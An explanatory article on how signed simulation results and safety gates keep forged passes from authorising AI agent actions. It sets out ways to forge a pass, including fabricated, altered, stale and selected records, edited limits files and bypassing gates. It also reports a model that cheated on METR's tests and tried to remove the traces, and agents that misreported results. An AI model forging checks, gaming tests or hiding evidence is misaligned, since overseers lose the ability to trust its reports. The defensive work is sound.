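# Signed simulation results: how forged safety checks are kept from authorising AI agent actions

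## Safety checks as permissions, and what hashes and signatures do

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out actions as well as producing text. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) gives the examples of booking a flight, approving an invoice, deploying code and moving a robot. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so the people who run agents often check them first. A simulator may predict the action's effect, a test suite may run the agent's code, or a policy evaluator may compare the request with a set of rules. The action goes ahead only if the check reports a pass.

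The protection depends on the report as much as on the check. Even a good simulator doesn't help if the agent, or an intruder who has taken over part of the system, can fake a pass. The usual defence is to sign the report cryptographically, so that the component that allows the action can tell where the report came from and whether anyone has changed it since it was signed.

### From proposal to execution

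The agent proposes an action. A checking system (the simulator, test runner or policy evaluator) examines the proposal and produces a verdict such as PASS or FAIL. The verdict goes into a result record, a structured statement of what the system checked, how and when. A safety gate reads the record and allows or refuses the action. If the gate allows it, an executor, which holds the credentials for the real machine or service, carries it out. If the record is signed, the signer is the party or device whose private key signs it. The signer may be the checking system itself or a separate service.

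In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of agent research, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue for a similar division between the action a model proposes, the policy decision made by the software around it, and the final authorisation by the service being called, because a well-formed request can still be wrong. It may break an institution's rule, or belong to a series of permitted requests that together do something nobody would have permitted.

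Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built a path of this kind for process plants and tested it in simulation. When a monitoring component detects a fault, one language-model agent chooses a recovery path and another turns it into commands, such as opening a valve to 30% or starting a pump at half speed. A simulation service runs those commands from the plant's current state, with the fault present. A largely rule-based validator then compares the predicted behaviour with the plant's interlocks and operating limits, and returns Approve or Revise. If it returns Revise, it also sends back the reasons for another attempt. If no plan passes within a time limit, a conventional safety system takes over.

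The trials show why the validator is useful. On a simulated mixing module with four tanks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini completed all 60 runs, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini completed 51. In the runs with a degraded main pump, GPT-4o-mini kept switching that pump on, and the plan did not permit 71 of the 184 activations the model ordered. Vyas and colleagues are concerned with a model that makes mistakes, which is a separate problem from something tampering with the word "Approve".

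### Why the verdict works as a permission

A gate normally acts on the simulation's verdict without repeating the simulation. PASS therefore works as a permission, and anyone who can write it where the gate reads the verdict can authorise the action, whatever the simulator computed.

The code-hosting service GitHub has a similar system, in which a project's owner can require certain status checks to pass before a proposed change merges into a protected branch. According to GitHub's documentation page *Status checks*, anyone with write permission to the project can set the state of any check, and a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block the merge, even if the check is required. A coding agent with write access could therefore report a pass for tests that never ran.

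GitHub added a partial remedy in December 2021, described in its *Ensure required status checks provided by the intended app* (2021). A project owner can name the one application that must supply a given check, and a status from any other application or user then prevents the merge. Existing checks continued to accept a status from any application until somebody changed the setting. The remedy ties the permission to a source, as a digital signature does, but the receiver can verify a signature without relying on the platform's record of who reported what.

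The weak point may also be between the gate and the executor. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a research system in which an issuer signs an approval, an adapter reconstructs the request about to be sent, and a gate compares the two. An "effect service" then performs the operation, which in the experiments is a file upload. The service requires a receipt that reads "execute" and matches the approved action, but it does not require the gate's signature on that receipt. Wang acknowledges that anyone with the shared access credential could forge one, so the design relies on the program that calls the service being trustworthy. An agent with its own copy of the executor's credentials can bypass the gate without forging anything.

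### Checking an agent once, or checking every action

Some checks happen once, before an agent is deployed. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes running an agent through simulated scenarios and issuing a signed "Trust Certificate". An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is Approved. Between 80% and 95%, it is Conditional, and a human must agree before deployment. Below 80%, it is Rejected, and a gate blocks deployment. The certificate covers one combination of code, model version and rule base, and a change to any of them voids it. The simulation runner and the gate are only proposed designs, the thresholds are illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform in question.

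Other checks happen before each action. In Wang's system, an approval covers one exact request and works once. In one of his examples, policy lets an agent refund up to 60 units on an order, and the agent gets approval for 40. If it then asks to refund 30, the approval does not apply, even though the sum is smaller, because the issuer reviewed a different request.

A forged deployment certificate is more useful to an attacker than a forged approval for a single action, because it covers everything the agent does until the certificate expires or somebody withdraws it. A check before deployment can also only sample the situations an agent may meet, so it cannot examine the actual request that later causes trouble. Checking each action does examine that request, but adds work every time. The two kinds of check work well together. *Proof of Execution* (2026) requires one signed "allow" for an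 agent's whole run and, for every action with an outside effect, an earlier signed "allow" from a gateway that covers that kind of action. The approval of the run establishes that it had authority to begin, while the gateway approvals are needed to stop the agent from going outside its permitted scope.

### The pump example: six kinds of forged pass

Water networks are well suited to a safety check before each action because good simulators for them already exist. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes EPANET, a program from the US Environmental Protection Agency, as the standard tool for modelling these networks, and notes that other software can control it through Python.

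The following case is invented. An agent asks to raise a water pump from 4.0 to 5.5 bar. The site allows a peak pressure of 8.0 bar. The honest simulation of the change peaks at 9.1 bar, so the verdict is FAIL and the gate should refuse. A forged pass, in the sense used here, is any pass that leads a gate to allow an action which the honest check, applied now, would not support. The agent could obtain one in six ways:

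1. It writes a record containing PASS itself, without running any simulation. This pass is *fabricated*.
2. It takes the real record, changes 9.1 bar to 7.1 and FAIL to PASS, and hands it on. This pass is *altered*.
3. It asks for 5.5 bar but presents a genuine pass for a rise to 4.5 bar. This pass is *misapplied*.
4. It presents yesterday's genuine pass for 5.5 bar. The simulator issued it while a relief line was open, which kept the peak down, and the line is now shut. This pass is *stale*.
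5. Before the run, it edits the file of site limits so that the permitted peak lies above 9.1 bar. The simulator computes 9.1 bar correctly, compares it with the wrong limit and returns PASS. This is a *corrupted run*.
6. The simulator draws the town's water demand at random for each run. The agent reruns it with new random demand until one run stays below 8.0 bar, then submits that run and withholds the failures. This pass is *selected*.

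An intruder could do any of these in the agent's place. A forged pass in this broad sense can also arise without bad intent, and the gate will then allow the same unsafe action. A cache that keeps results too long will serve stale passes, and a retry loop written to handle crashed runs will produce selected passes if it also retries after a FAIL.

A fabricated or altered record contains content that the checking system never produced. A misapplied, stale or selected pass is real simulator output that the agent presents unchanged, and so is a pass from a corrupted run, whose input was damaged. Cryptographic checks work very differently on these two groups.

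### Hashes, message authentication codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing 9.1 to 7.1 in the record gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest, so a gate that already has the correct digest from a reliable source can detect any edit to the record.

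But computing a hash requires no secret, so an agent that edits the record can compute a new digest and send it with the edited version, and the two will match. Wang's system uses digests to check that two descriptions of an action agree in their details. A match doesn't show that the action is safe or that anyone approved it.

A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key. The sender and receiver must both have this key beforehand, as *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains. The sender runs an algorithm on the record and the key to produce a short tag. The receiver repeats the computation with the same key and compares the tags. NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008) specifies the common variant, HMAC, which builds the tag from an ordinary hash function and the shared key. Without the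 key, the agent in the pump example cannot produce a valid tag for a made-up PASS.

The drawback of a MAC is that anyone who can verify a tag can also create one, because the receiver checks a tag by creating it again. This may be adequate for one simulator and one gate, since a gate that could forge a pass could already let the action through without one. But if the executor, a second gate and an auditor also need to verify results, each needs a copy of the key, and anyone with a copy can issue a PASS. TechTarget's *What is a message authentication code (MAC)?* states that a MAC offers no way to prove who created a message, so after an accident the tag cannot be used to establish who wrote the record.

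A digital signature removes this drawback by using two related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs it. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can generate a signature, and anyone can verify it with the public key. Write *m* for the result record, H for the hash function, *sk* for the private key and *pk* for the public key. In the usual arrangement the signer computes

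digest *d* = H(*m*), then signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *d*)

and sends *m* and *s* to the gate. The gate computes the digest afresh from the record it received and evaluates

Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*),

which comes out as valid or invalid. If a single character of the record has changed on the way, the digest differs and verification fails. The executor and the auditor can run the same test, and so can the agent, because the public key is of no use for signing. The standard approves three families of algorithm, known as RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA; Wang's system uses Ed25519, a member of the last. In August 2024 the US government approved two further standards, meant to withstand attack by future quantum computers.

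### What a valid signature proves

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The first assurance depends on the private key staying secret, which the mathematics cannot guarantee. Successful verification establishes that the signature on exactly these bytes was made with the private key matching this public key, but not who was using that key. A thief may have copied it, or the signer may be a service that signs whatever it receives, in which case the agent in the pump example can upload a fabricated PASS and get a valid signature. The gate must also hold the right public key, because an attacker who can replace it with another can sign with the matching private key.

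A valid signature does not show that the signed content is true. "Peak 7.1 bar, PASS" can carry a valid signature when the real peak would be 9.1 bar. Wang makes the same point about approvals, where the signature authenticates the issuer's statement but does not prove that the issuer's software applied the policy correctly. Zhu and Cai make it about the signed descriptions that agents use to advertise their abilities to one another. The signature protects a description from tampering but does not show that the agent is competent.

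Suppose that in the pump example the simulator signs its own results, the agent cannot reach the private key, and the gate has the correct public key. The fabricated record fails verification because the agent cannot sign it, and the altered record fails because its digest no longer matches the signature. The genuine pass for 4.5 bar still verifies, and the gate will refuse it only if it compares the action in the record with the action the agent is requesting. Yesterday's pass also verifies, and to reject it the gate needs information showing that the relief line has since closed. The corrupted run has a valid signature because the simulator did produce that result, using an unprotected limits file. The one lucky run also has a valid signature, which does not show that earlier runs failed.

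## How a failing check is made to look like a pass

A signature protects a verdict only after signing. Much of the published evidence concerns an earlier stage, before the checking system has reached its verdict. The checking system has to base that verdict on something it reads, such as a log, a web page or a file of test results. If the system being checked can write to the same place, it can supply its own verdict.

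In the invented pump example, suppose the simulator writes its log to a shared folder, and a small program builds the result record by searching the log for the word PASS. The original log shows a peak of 9.1 bar and ends in FAIL. An agent with write access to the folder adds a line containing PASS, so the program records a pass and the signer signs it. The signature is valid, and nobody has stolen the key. This is a corrupted run rather than an altered record, because the agent interfered before the record existed.

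Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that AI agents make this sort of fault more pressing. Security analysts have usually assumed that the artefact they examine takes no part in the examination. A coding agent may now write a patch, its tests and a fluent explanation of why it works, and a hurried reviewer may accept the explanation in place of evidence. Dykstra's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how exposed such checks are in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. They audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task.

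A false pass may come from forgery, where somebody changes the evidence to get an action through; from gaming, where an agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task; or from honest misreporting, where the agent gets the result wrong by mistake. The PASS looks the same in all three cases, but they need different defences.

### Forged confirmations in security testing

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on deliberate forgery. The tools in the study send a probe to a website or service, read the response and decide whether the attack worked. Fixed rules make some of these decisions, for instance by searching the response for an error message, and language models make others. The study's main pipeline labels a rule's decision "confirmed by observation" and treats a model's decision as an opinion.

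The forged verdict here is "vulnerable", whereas an agent facing a safety gate would need "safe". But the mechanism is the same, and people and programs act on the label much as a gate acts on PASS. The label can move a finding up a queue or open a deployment gate.

Fujiyama and Shamim predict whether an attacker can forge a decision *D* from two properties, which an auditor can read from the source code:

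G(*D*) = R(*D*) × K(*D*)

R is 1 if input the attacker controls reaches the decision, and 0 otherwise. K is 1 if the attacker can know the value that determines the decision. When both are 1, the mechanism should be forgeable. Attacks forged nine of the pipeline's 15 confirmation mechanisms but could not reach the other six, which relied on a secret the tester generated, a callback to the tester's own server, or a separate reading of what the target had stored. Elaborate rules were no safer than simple ones. One mechanism with a single time threshold was forged. Of the six that were not forged, the one with the longest list of markers was protected because the tester had planted the data it searched for.

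The criterion was drawn from 15 cases and might fit only those, so the researchers tested it on 16 others, fixing their predictions before writing any attack. Under their original definition of the attacker's powers, 13 predictions were right. All 16 were right only after they widened that definition in response to a wrong prediction.

The largest test used public templates for a vulnerability scanner, with 12,203 confirmation mechanisms from 1,611 contributors. Excluding those that already fired on a harmless page, offered nothing to write to or could not be scored left 10,925. The test considered two adversaries, a third party and a hostile host. The third party controls what the target sends back, perhaps after breaking into a service behind it, but cannot see the tester's secrets or trigger the callbacks. The hostile host is the scanned machine itself. It receives the callback address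 and the secret inside the probe, so it can send the expected signal at any time.

| Adversary | Forged | Resisted | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | 10,325 | 15 | 585 |
| Hostile host | 10,894 | 22 | 0 |

The second row totals nine fewer mechanisms than the first, which does not affect the conclusion. These results are theoretical, because a program built each forged response against the template's written matching rule and attacked no live machine. By definition, the third party cannot reach the 585, because it cannot write to the channel they read.

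An AI agent under test can be either an outsider or a hostile host. If the tests run on a machine the agent controls, it resembles a hostile host. It can access any secret the tester places there, so keeping the secret from outsiders doesn't help.

### Rules and AI judges

Fujiyama and Shamim found that a fixed rule was easier to fool than a language model. They took 147 findings that every rule and model had correctly declined to confirm, and let the attacker write a growing share of the response. The rule was fooled once the attacker wrote 2% of the text, about six characters in a response of median length. The judges were eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters. Their median threshold was 50%, about 157 characters, and three of them were hardly fooled at any share.

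Judges did worse against a search for the shortest forgery that would work. The search changed the verdicts of all four judges in eight or nine of 12 cases each, including one judge that had looked immune in the earlier test. The median forgery lengths were between 20 and 79 characters, but three characters were enough to defeat the weakest rules.

A rule that matches words takes no account of their meaning. Adding an English sentence stating that no password was returned caused both text-matching versions of one check to report an exposure in 88% of cases, although the sentence would reassure a human reader. Stricter versions that ignored ordinary prose either were defeated by a single forged data field or raised false alarms on about two-thirds or more of unmodified responses.

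Putting judges behind the rule raised the attack success rate from 97% to 99%, because the combination confirmed a finding whenever either the rule or the judges did. Attacks succeeded only 6% of the time against a majority vote of judges alone, so the label indicating the most certainty came from the decision that was easiest to forge. However, the majority vote also recognised only 55% of the findings that the pipeline had confirmed on unmodified evidence.

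The proposed remedy is to take the deciding evidence from somewhere the attacker cannot write to. The revised policy confirms a finding if one of the mechanisms the attacker cannot reach fires, or if at least two of the mechanisms the attacker can reach agree. Across 1,932 attacked cases, this cut successful forgery from 97% to zero. The second condition still relies on evidence the attacker controls, so an attacker who triggered two of those mechanisms together would get through. The zero holds only for the attacks that were tested.

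The policy also confirmed 18% of the 39 findings that the original rules had confirmed. Fujiyama and Shamim recovered the rest by adding a third verdict, "escalate", which sends doubtful cases to a person. The revised policy lost no findings and sent no clean evidence to review, but it sent 97% of the attacked evidence there, so an attacker who can no longer forge a result can still use up the reviewers' time. The protection fails altogether against a hostile host.

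The exact rates may not carry over to other systems. One application supplied 84% of the evidence from the pipeline, the judges did not include the large commercial models, and the findings treated as genuine were verified only by the pipeline's own mechanisms, which can be forged. Shamim works for OmiCore, the company that develops the pipeline, and Fujiyama volunteers there. The counts for the public templates, which do not depend on OmiCore's product, are the stronger evidence that the fault is common.

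### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can game a score without falsifying any record. It finds a way to pass that the test's designers did not intend, and the scorer itself issues the pass. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR tested the model on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

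On that basis the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

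All three calculations use the same model and the same runs. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest because the calculations differ in which passes they accept. METR could choose which passes to accept because it had identified the runs in which the model cheated. A gate that receives only a verdict cannot detect the cheating, and a signature on the verdict would not reveal it, since the scorer really did return a pass.

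The line between gaming a check and forging its result is not always clear. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model took advantage of faults in the test setup and got hold of solutions it was not meant to see, then tried to remove the traces. Taking a hidden solution is gaming, but removing the traces also falsifies the evidence a reviewer would use to discount the pass.

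### Forged labels and forged records

One response to unreliable evidence is to label each item with its source and have the agent or gate trust only items labelled as official. An attacker may then forge the label. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this with false warnings, which stop an action that should go ahead, rather than false passes. The experiment is still useful here because it separates a label inside a message from the record used to check that label.

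The agents worked on office tasks in a simulated environment. Xiao planted a fabricated "urgent compliance hold", marked as coming from an unverified outside source, in material the agents had to read. The correct response was to carry on, checking first if necessary. Telling the agents to put caution first made the attack much more effective. Across 51 tasks, the share that Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed without the hold but failed with it rose from 9.8% to 86.3%.

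As a defence, Xiao tagged each record with the trust level of its source. The agents also had instructions to look for confirmation of any low-trust warning, either in an official record or in the content itself, before stopping work. Xiao then forged the tags so that the false warning appeared to come from a verified, authoritative system.

The forged tags changed little. Three models each attempted 15 document tasks, making 45 runs under each condition. The agents withheld the action in four runs when the tags were truthful and in four when they were forged. When Xiao also altered the official record to show the document's approval as revoked, the agents withheld the action in 43 runs. Withholding was then the right decision, given what the record showed. Control of the record is valuable to an attacker because the agents follow it.

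The contrast was weaker in a second set of tasks, which involved publishing documents. The agents held back in 18 of 48 runs with truthful tags, 17 with forged tags and 32 with an altered record. The samples are small, with one run per task, and a language model judged the outcomes. Xiao also supplied the truthful tags directly, so the experiment does not show how a working system would authenticate them.

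A "verified: true" field in a safety gate's result record is only a label, and anyone who can write the record can write the field. Checking the field against an independent source helps only if the attacker cannot change that source. GitHub's status checks, in their default form, do not meet this condition.

### Forged simulations on supercomputers

Simulation adds another difficulty because a program can run correctly and still produce a false result. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, considers agents that launch simulations on supercomputers. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the runtime described in the paper and the accompanying hardware security device, so the paper's claims about these products need independent confirmation, but its account of how results can be forged does not depend on them.

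An agent of this sort writes the input files and submits the job with its user's full credentials. If someone hijacks the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a document, it can run a different build of the simulation code or change one parameter or one line of the input. It can also rewrite a file that the running job reads, such as a table of material properties or the saved state from which a job resumes. Or it can leave the simulation unchanged and report numbers that the run never produced.

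A result forged in any of these ways still has the expected columns, units and file names, so it is harder to notice than a job that wastes computing time, which shows up in the accounts. Metere considers a change to a running simulation the hardest to detect, because the program computes every later step from the false state. Running the job again may not expose the forgery, since honest runs can also differ slightly, and an altered table of properties would give the same wrong answer each time.

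Enclawed's runtime protects part of this chain. Before a job starts, a launch gate compares the agent's command with the site's policy and refuses anything it cannot fully interpret. The policy can restrict the agent to named programs, and the gate blocks attempts to substitute a different software library. While the job runs, a supervisor monitors its processes. Each process may continue only while it holds a short-lived permission, which depends on signed messages from a hardware device attached to the machine. If the device reports tampering, the supervisor kills the process. The runtime also logs each launch, with a digest of any script the agent submitted.

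In Metere's trials, the gate refused all 24 launches that agents attempted because of planted instructions, and it allowed all 108 legitimate launches. The trials ran on a single machine and tested control over which programs start, not whether the programs' answers are right. Even that control is only partial, because the gate approves a file's location and relies on the site's permissions to stop anyone replacing the file.

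The runtime does not examine the contents of the input, the files or memory of a running job, or the agent's account of the result. In the invented pump example, it could ensure that the approved simulator ran, but it would not detect an edited limits file. For calculations with serious consequences, Metere leaves four checks to the site:

1. The site sets the input files and parameters itself.
2. The job runs under an account that the agent cannot use.
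3. The site recomputes each result from the simulation's own output and does not rely on the agent's report.
4. Someone independently verifies every number that feeds into a decision.

The first two keep the agent away from the calculation. One of Metere's experiments showed that the other two would be needed even if every agent were honest.

### Wrong reports without an attacker

In that experiment, 16 agents each had to simulate a fluid at an assigned temperature and report its average pressure. All used Gemma 4, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. Metere had planted hostile instructions for four of the agents to test the launch gate, but nobody had told any of them to falsify a pressure. In the most successful of three complete runs, 15 agents simulated the right temperature and ten reported a pressure. Only five of those pressures were within 1% of the value in the agent's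 own log.

Some of the errors were obvious. One agent reported 2,606 where its log gave 1.395, because it had added up the readings without dividing by their number. Another reported 0.650 where the log gave 0.759, an error nobody would notice from the number alone. In an earlier run with vaguer instructions, 12 agents left out the temperature setting, so the program used its default, but the agents labelled the results with the temperature they should have used. None of the eight pressures reported in that run was correct.

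Metere found these errors only by recalculating the pressures from the logs. The wrong reports had the expected format, and every launch behind them complied with the site's policy. Clearer instructions did help, and a more capable model might make fewer mistakes, but a correctly formatted report is not enough for a gate to rule them out.

If the agent signs its own report, the signature preserves any mistake in it. Taking the pressure directly from the simulator's output would remove arithmetic and copying errors. It would not catch the runs at the wrong temperature, because the simulator correctly calculates the pressure for the temperature it was given. To catch those, the gate needs a record of the settings the simulator used, so that it can compare them with the settings in the request.

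## What a signed simulation result must contain

The result record must list a run's settings so that a gate can compare them with the request, and each of the other kinds of forged pass requires further information in the record. In the invented pump example, suppose the site requires four simulated runs for every pressure change, one each at the town's morning, midday, evening and night water demand, with some random variation. With the change to 5.5 bar, the pressure peaks at 9.1 bar in the night run, when the town draws the least water, so the simulator signs a FAIL. The digests below are illustrative and shortened (a real SHA-256 digest has 64 hexadecimal characters).

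```json
{
  "type": "simulation-result/v1",
  "action": "sha256:7c1e...",
  "agent": "sha256:b204...",
  "start_state": "sha256:e95a...",
  "start_pressure_bar": 4.0,
  "simulator": "sha256:18d3...",
  "limits_file": "sha256:c6f0...",
  "scenario_set": "sha256:42ab...",
  "seeds": [101, 102, 103, 104],
  "results_root": "sha256:f37d...",
  "peak_bar": 9.1,
  "limit_bar": 8.0,
  "verdict": "FAIL",
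  "signer": "site-simulator-key-1",
  "issued": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T09:05:00Z",
  "one_time_number": "5d20..."
}
```

The signature is sent alongside the record and covers every field in it, so the gate can detect fabricated or altered records. The `signer` field only identifies which public key to use. The gate must find that key in its own list, because anyone can type a name into a field. Most of the other fields address harder cases, in which the record is genuine but the pass is still wrong.

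### What each field is for

The `action` digest covers a full description of the request, which names the pump, the new pressure and the unit. The gate computes the digest of the request it has received and compares the two. If someone reuses a pass for a rise to 4.5 bar to request a different pressure, the digests won't match. The comparison can't detect a change to any detail the description omits. Without the pump's name, for example, a pass for one pump would work for every pump on the site.

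The `agent` digest identifies the version of the agent that requested the simulation. For a single change of pressure, the physics does not depend on which agent makes the request, but the field matters if the agent will keep controlling the process, for instance by choosing how fast to raise the pressure, or if the site accepts requests only from an agent it has reviewed. A digest of the agent's program alone is not enough to identify the version. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests that later acquires a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. The program digest still matches because the program has not changed, but the agent can now do things nobody reviewed.

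Zhou's certificate names the model and includes a digest of the agent's full tool list, which gives each tool's identifier, version and code hash. When the agent asks for access, the verifier recomputes the digest and refuses access if the two differ. The digest excludes conversations and memories because they change with every exchange. The method is weaker for closed-source tools, where Zhou hashes only the public description (name, version and interface). If a supplier changes what such a tool does but keeps the description, the digest stays the same.

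The `start_state` digest exposes a stale pass. Yesterday's pass came from a simulation with the relief line open, so its digest won't match if the line is now shut. Even a change from 4.00 to 4.01 bar gives an unrelated digest, so a digest of live sensor readings would almost never match twice. It makes more sense to hash values that change in steps, such as valve positions, and to record continuous readings as plain numbers that the gate can compare within a tolerance, so the starting pressure has its own field.

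The next three digests, for the simulator, the limits file and the scenario set, are meant to expose a corrupted run. The gate needs the correct digests beforehand, from whoever maintains those files. If the agent raises the permitted peak in the limits file, the file's digest no longer matches the one the site published. This works only if the digest comes from the bytes the simulator loaded. If a separate program hashes the file first, the agent can change the file before the simulator loads it. A tampered simulator could also report the untampered simulator's digest, so whether the gate can trust this field depends on who fills it in.

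The `scenario_set` digest prevents an easier trick, leaving out the night run. The `seeds` fix the random part of the demand, so anyone with the same simulator, state and scenarios can repeat the four runs, apart from small differences between machines. The seeds don't by themselves reveal whether the agent tried many and reported only ones that passed, because a lucky seed looks like any other. They help prevent this if the agent can't choose them, for example because the gate sends them with its simulation request and refuses a record with different ones.

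The gate can repeat the final comparison if the record contains the measured peak. A gate with its own copy of the 8.0 bar limit would catch the corrupted run even if nobody had checked the file's digest. It would also catch the false `limit_bar`.

The gate should allow the action only if the peak is at or below 8.0 bar. When a simulation fails to find a solution, it may produce the special value "not a number", and any comparison with that value comes out false. The gate would then refuse the action, whereas a gate that refuses only if the peak is above 8.0 bar would let it through. The gate should also refuse any record whose verdict disagrees with its numbers.

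`issued` and `expires` make the pass valid for five minutes, and the one-time number allows the gate to accept it only once. The gate needs a reliable clock to enforce the time limit and a record of used numbers to prevent reuse.

### Canonical form and type labels

A hash function works on bytes, and the same content can have many different bytes. These two lines describe the same action:

```json
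{"pump": "P1", "to_bar": 5.5}
{"to_bar":5.50,"pump":"P1"}
```

The order of the fields, the spaces and the last zero differ, so the digests are unrelated. If the simulator hashes the first version and the gate rebuilds the second from the agent's request, the gate will refuse a valid pass. Both programs need to write the content in the same agreed way, called its canonical form. The usual scheme for JSON, RFC 8785, sorts the field names, removes the spaces and writes each number in only one way, so that 5.50 becomes 5.5 and 8.0 becomes 8.

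Nora Foundation's tutorial *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* lists four kinds of bug that recur in canonicalization code. Two involve the sort order of unusual characters and the handling of invalid ones. The other two involve numbers that are very large or small, and special cases such as negative zero and "not a number". Most of these bugs make a gate refuse a genuine record, which is inconvenient but safe.

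A signed record is dangerous when two programs can read the same bytes differently. Suppose the agent can get a record signed that contains the `verdict` field twice, first as FAIL and then as PASS. A signing service that reads the first value treats the record as an ordinary failure and signs it. A gate that reads the last value treats the record as a pass, and the signature is valid. Both the signer and the gate should reject any record with a repeated field.

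Another approach avoids the need for a canonical form of the record. The signer writes the record once, signs exactly those bytes and sends them unchanged, and the gate verifies the signature before interpreting them. Sigstore's *package dsse*, part of a widely used set of tools for signing software, defines an envelope for this purpose that holds the record, a label for its type, and a signature over both. The gate still needs a canonical form for the action digest, because it computes that digest from the request, not from what the signer sent.

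The type label prevents a signed statement of one kind from being passed off as another. Suppose the pump site also trains its operators on the simulator, with relaxed limits, and signs the exercise results with the same key. An exercise record might contain the same action, a peak of 9.1 bar, a limit of 10 bar and the verdict PASS. If nothing in the signed bytes distinguishes an exercise from a safety check, the agent can present the exercise record as a safety check. If the signature covers the label, changing "exercise-result" to "simulation-result" makes the signature invalid. The gate must also reject any statement that lacks the label it expects, and a separate key for exercises would be a sensible second precaution.

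In Sigstore's definition the signature covers a string built as follows, where LEN is the length in bytes and the parts have single spaces between them:

"DSSEv1" LEN(type) type LEN(record) record

For a record of 600 bytes with the type label used above, the string begins "DSSEv1 20 simulation-result/v1 600" and the record follows. The lengths show where the label ends and the record begins. If the signer joined the label and record without the lengths, the label "ab" with the record "c" would give the same bytes as the label "a" with the record "bc", and one signature would be valid for both.

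### One digest for four results

The record above gives only the highest peak. The site may also want to keep the four separate results in a form nobody can change later. Listing every result would make the record very long for a check with thousands of scenarios, so the `results_root` field holds a single digest from a Merkle tree, which commits the signer to all of them.

Take four results, each with its scenario, seed and peak: *r*₁ for the morning (7.2 bar), *r*₂ for midday (7.5 bar), *r*₃ for the evening (7.3 bar) and *r*₄ for the night (9.1 bar). The simulator hashes each result, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then joins and hashes the two digests that remain. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining end to end:

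*L*₁ = H(*r*₁), *L*₂ = H(*r*₂), *L*₃ = H(*r*₃), *L*₄ = H(*r*₄)

*A* = H(*L*₁ ‖ *L*₂), *B* = H(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄)

root = H(*A* ‖ *B*)

If somebody later changes the night peak to 7.1 bar, then *L*₄, *B* and the root all change, so the root no longer matches the one in the signed record.

A single hash of the whole list would reveal that edit just as well, but the tree also lets an auditor check one result without having the others. To check the night run, the auditor needs *r*₄, *L*₃ and *A*. The auditor hashes *r*₄ to get *L*₄, hashes *L*₃ and *L*₄ together to get *B*, and hashes *A* and *B* together to get the root. Checking one result takes two extra digests if there are four results, ten if there are 1,024, and 20 if there are about a million. Working implementations also put one marker before each result and a different one before each pair of digests. These markers serve the same purpose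 as the type label, on a smaller scale. Without them, somebody could pass off the pair *L*₁ ‖ *L*₂ as a result.

Selective checking suits an audit better than a gate's decision. An agent could show the gate the morning, midday and evening results, each with a valid proof, and withhold the night result. The gate must therefore require a result for every scenario in the set, or rely on the signed overall peak. The root also commits only to the results that went into the tree, so it provides no evidence of runs discarded beforehand.

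### Existing formats: in-toto and SLSA

The best-established formats for signed results come from software supply-chain security, which aims to show where a program came from and who checked it. The in-toto project provides a general framework for such claims, though its maintainers describe it as still under development.

According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a Statement has four parts: a label for the format, one or more subjects with their digests, a `predicateType` that identifies the kind of claim, and the claim itself, called the predicate. Each subject is a software artefact, but matching uses only the digest, whatever the artefact contains, so a file describing the pump request could be a subject. A subject may have digests from several hash algorithms, and a match on any one of them is enough. An attacker could therefore fool a gate that still accepts an old, broken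 algorithm, however strong the others are.

The in-toto predicate for test results contains a result, a configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, gave a warning or failed. The result is PASSED, WARNED or FAILED, according to autogov's *predicate* (2026), the documentation of a tool that produces these statements. A gate that blocks only on FAILED will let a WARNED action through. The configuration could list the simulator, the limits file and the scenario set. But each entry needs only one of an address, a digest or the content itself, and an entry with just an address would still look correct after someone had edited the file.

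SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for grading how securely software was built, has a format closer to what a gate needs, called the Verification Summary Attestation. A trusted verifier checks an artefact and its attestations against a policy and signs the outcome, PASSED or FAILED. Recipients can rely on the summary without seeing the underlying evidence, so a software producer can keep its suppliers or an unannounced security fix confidential.

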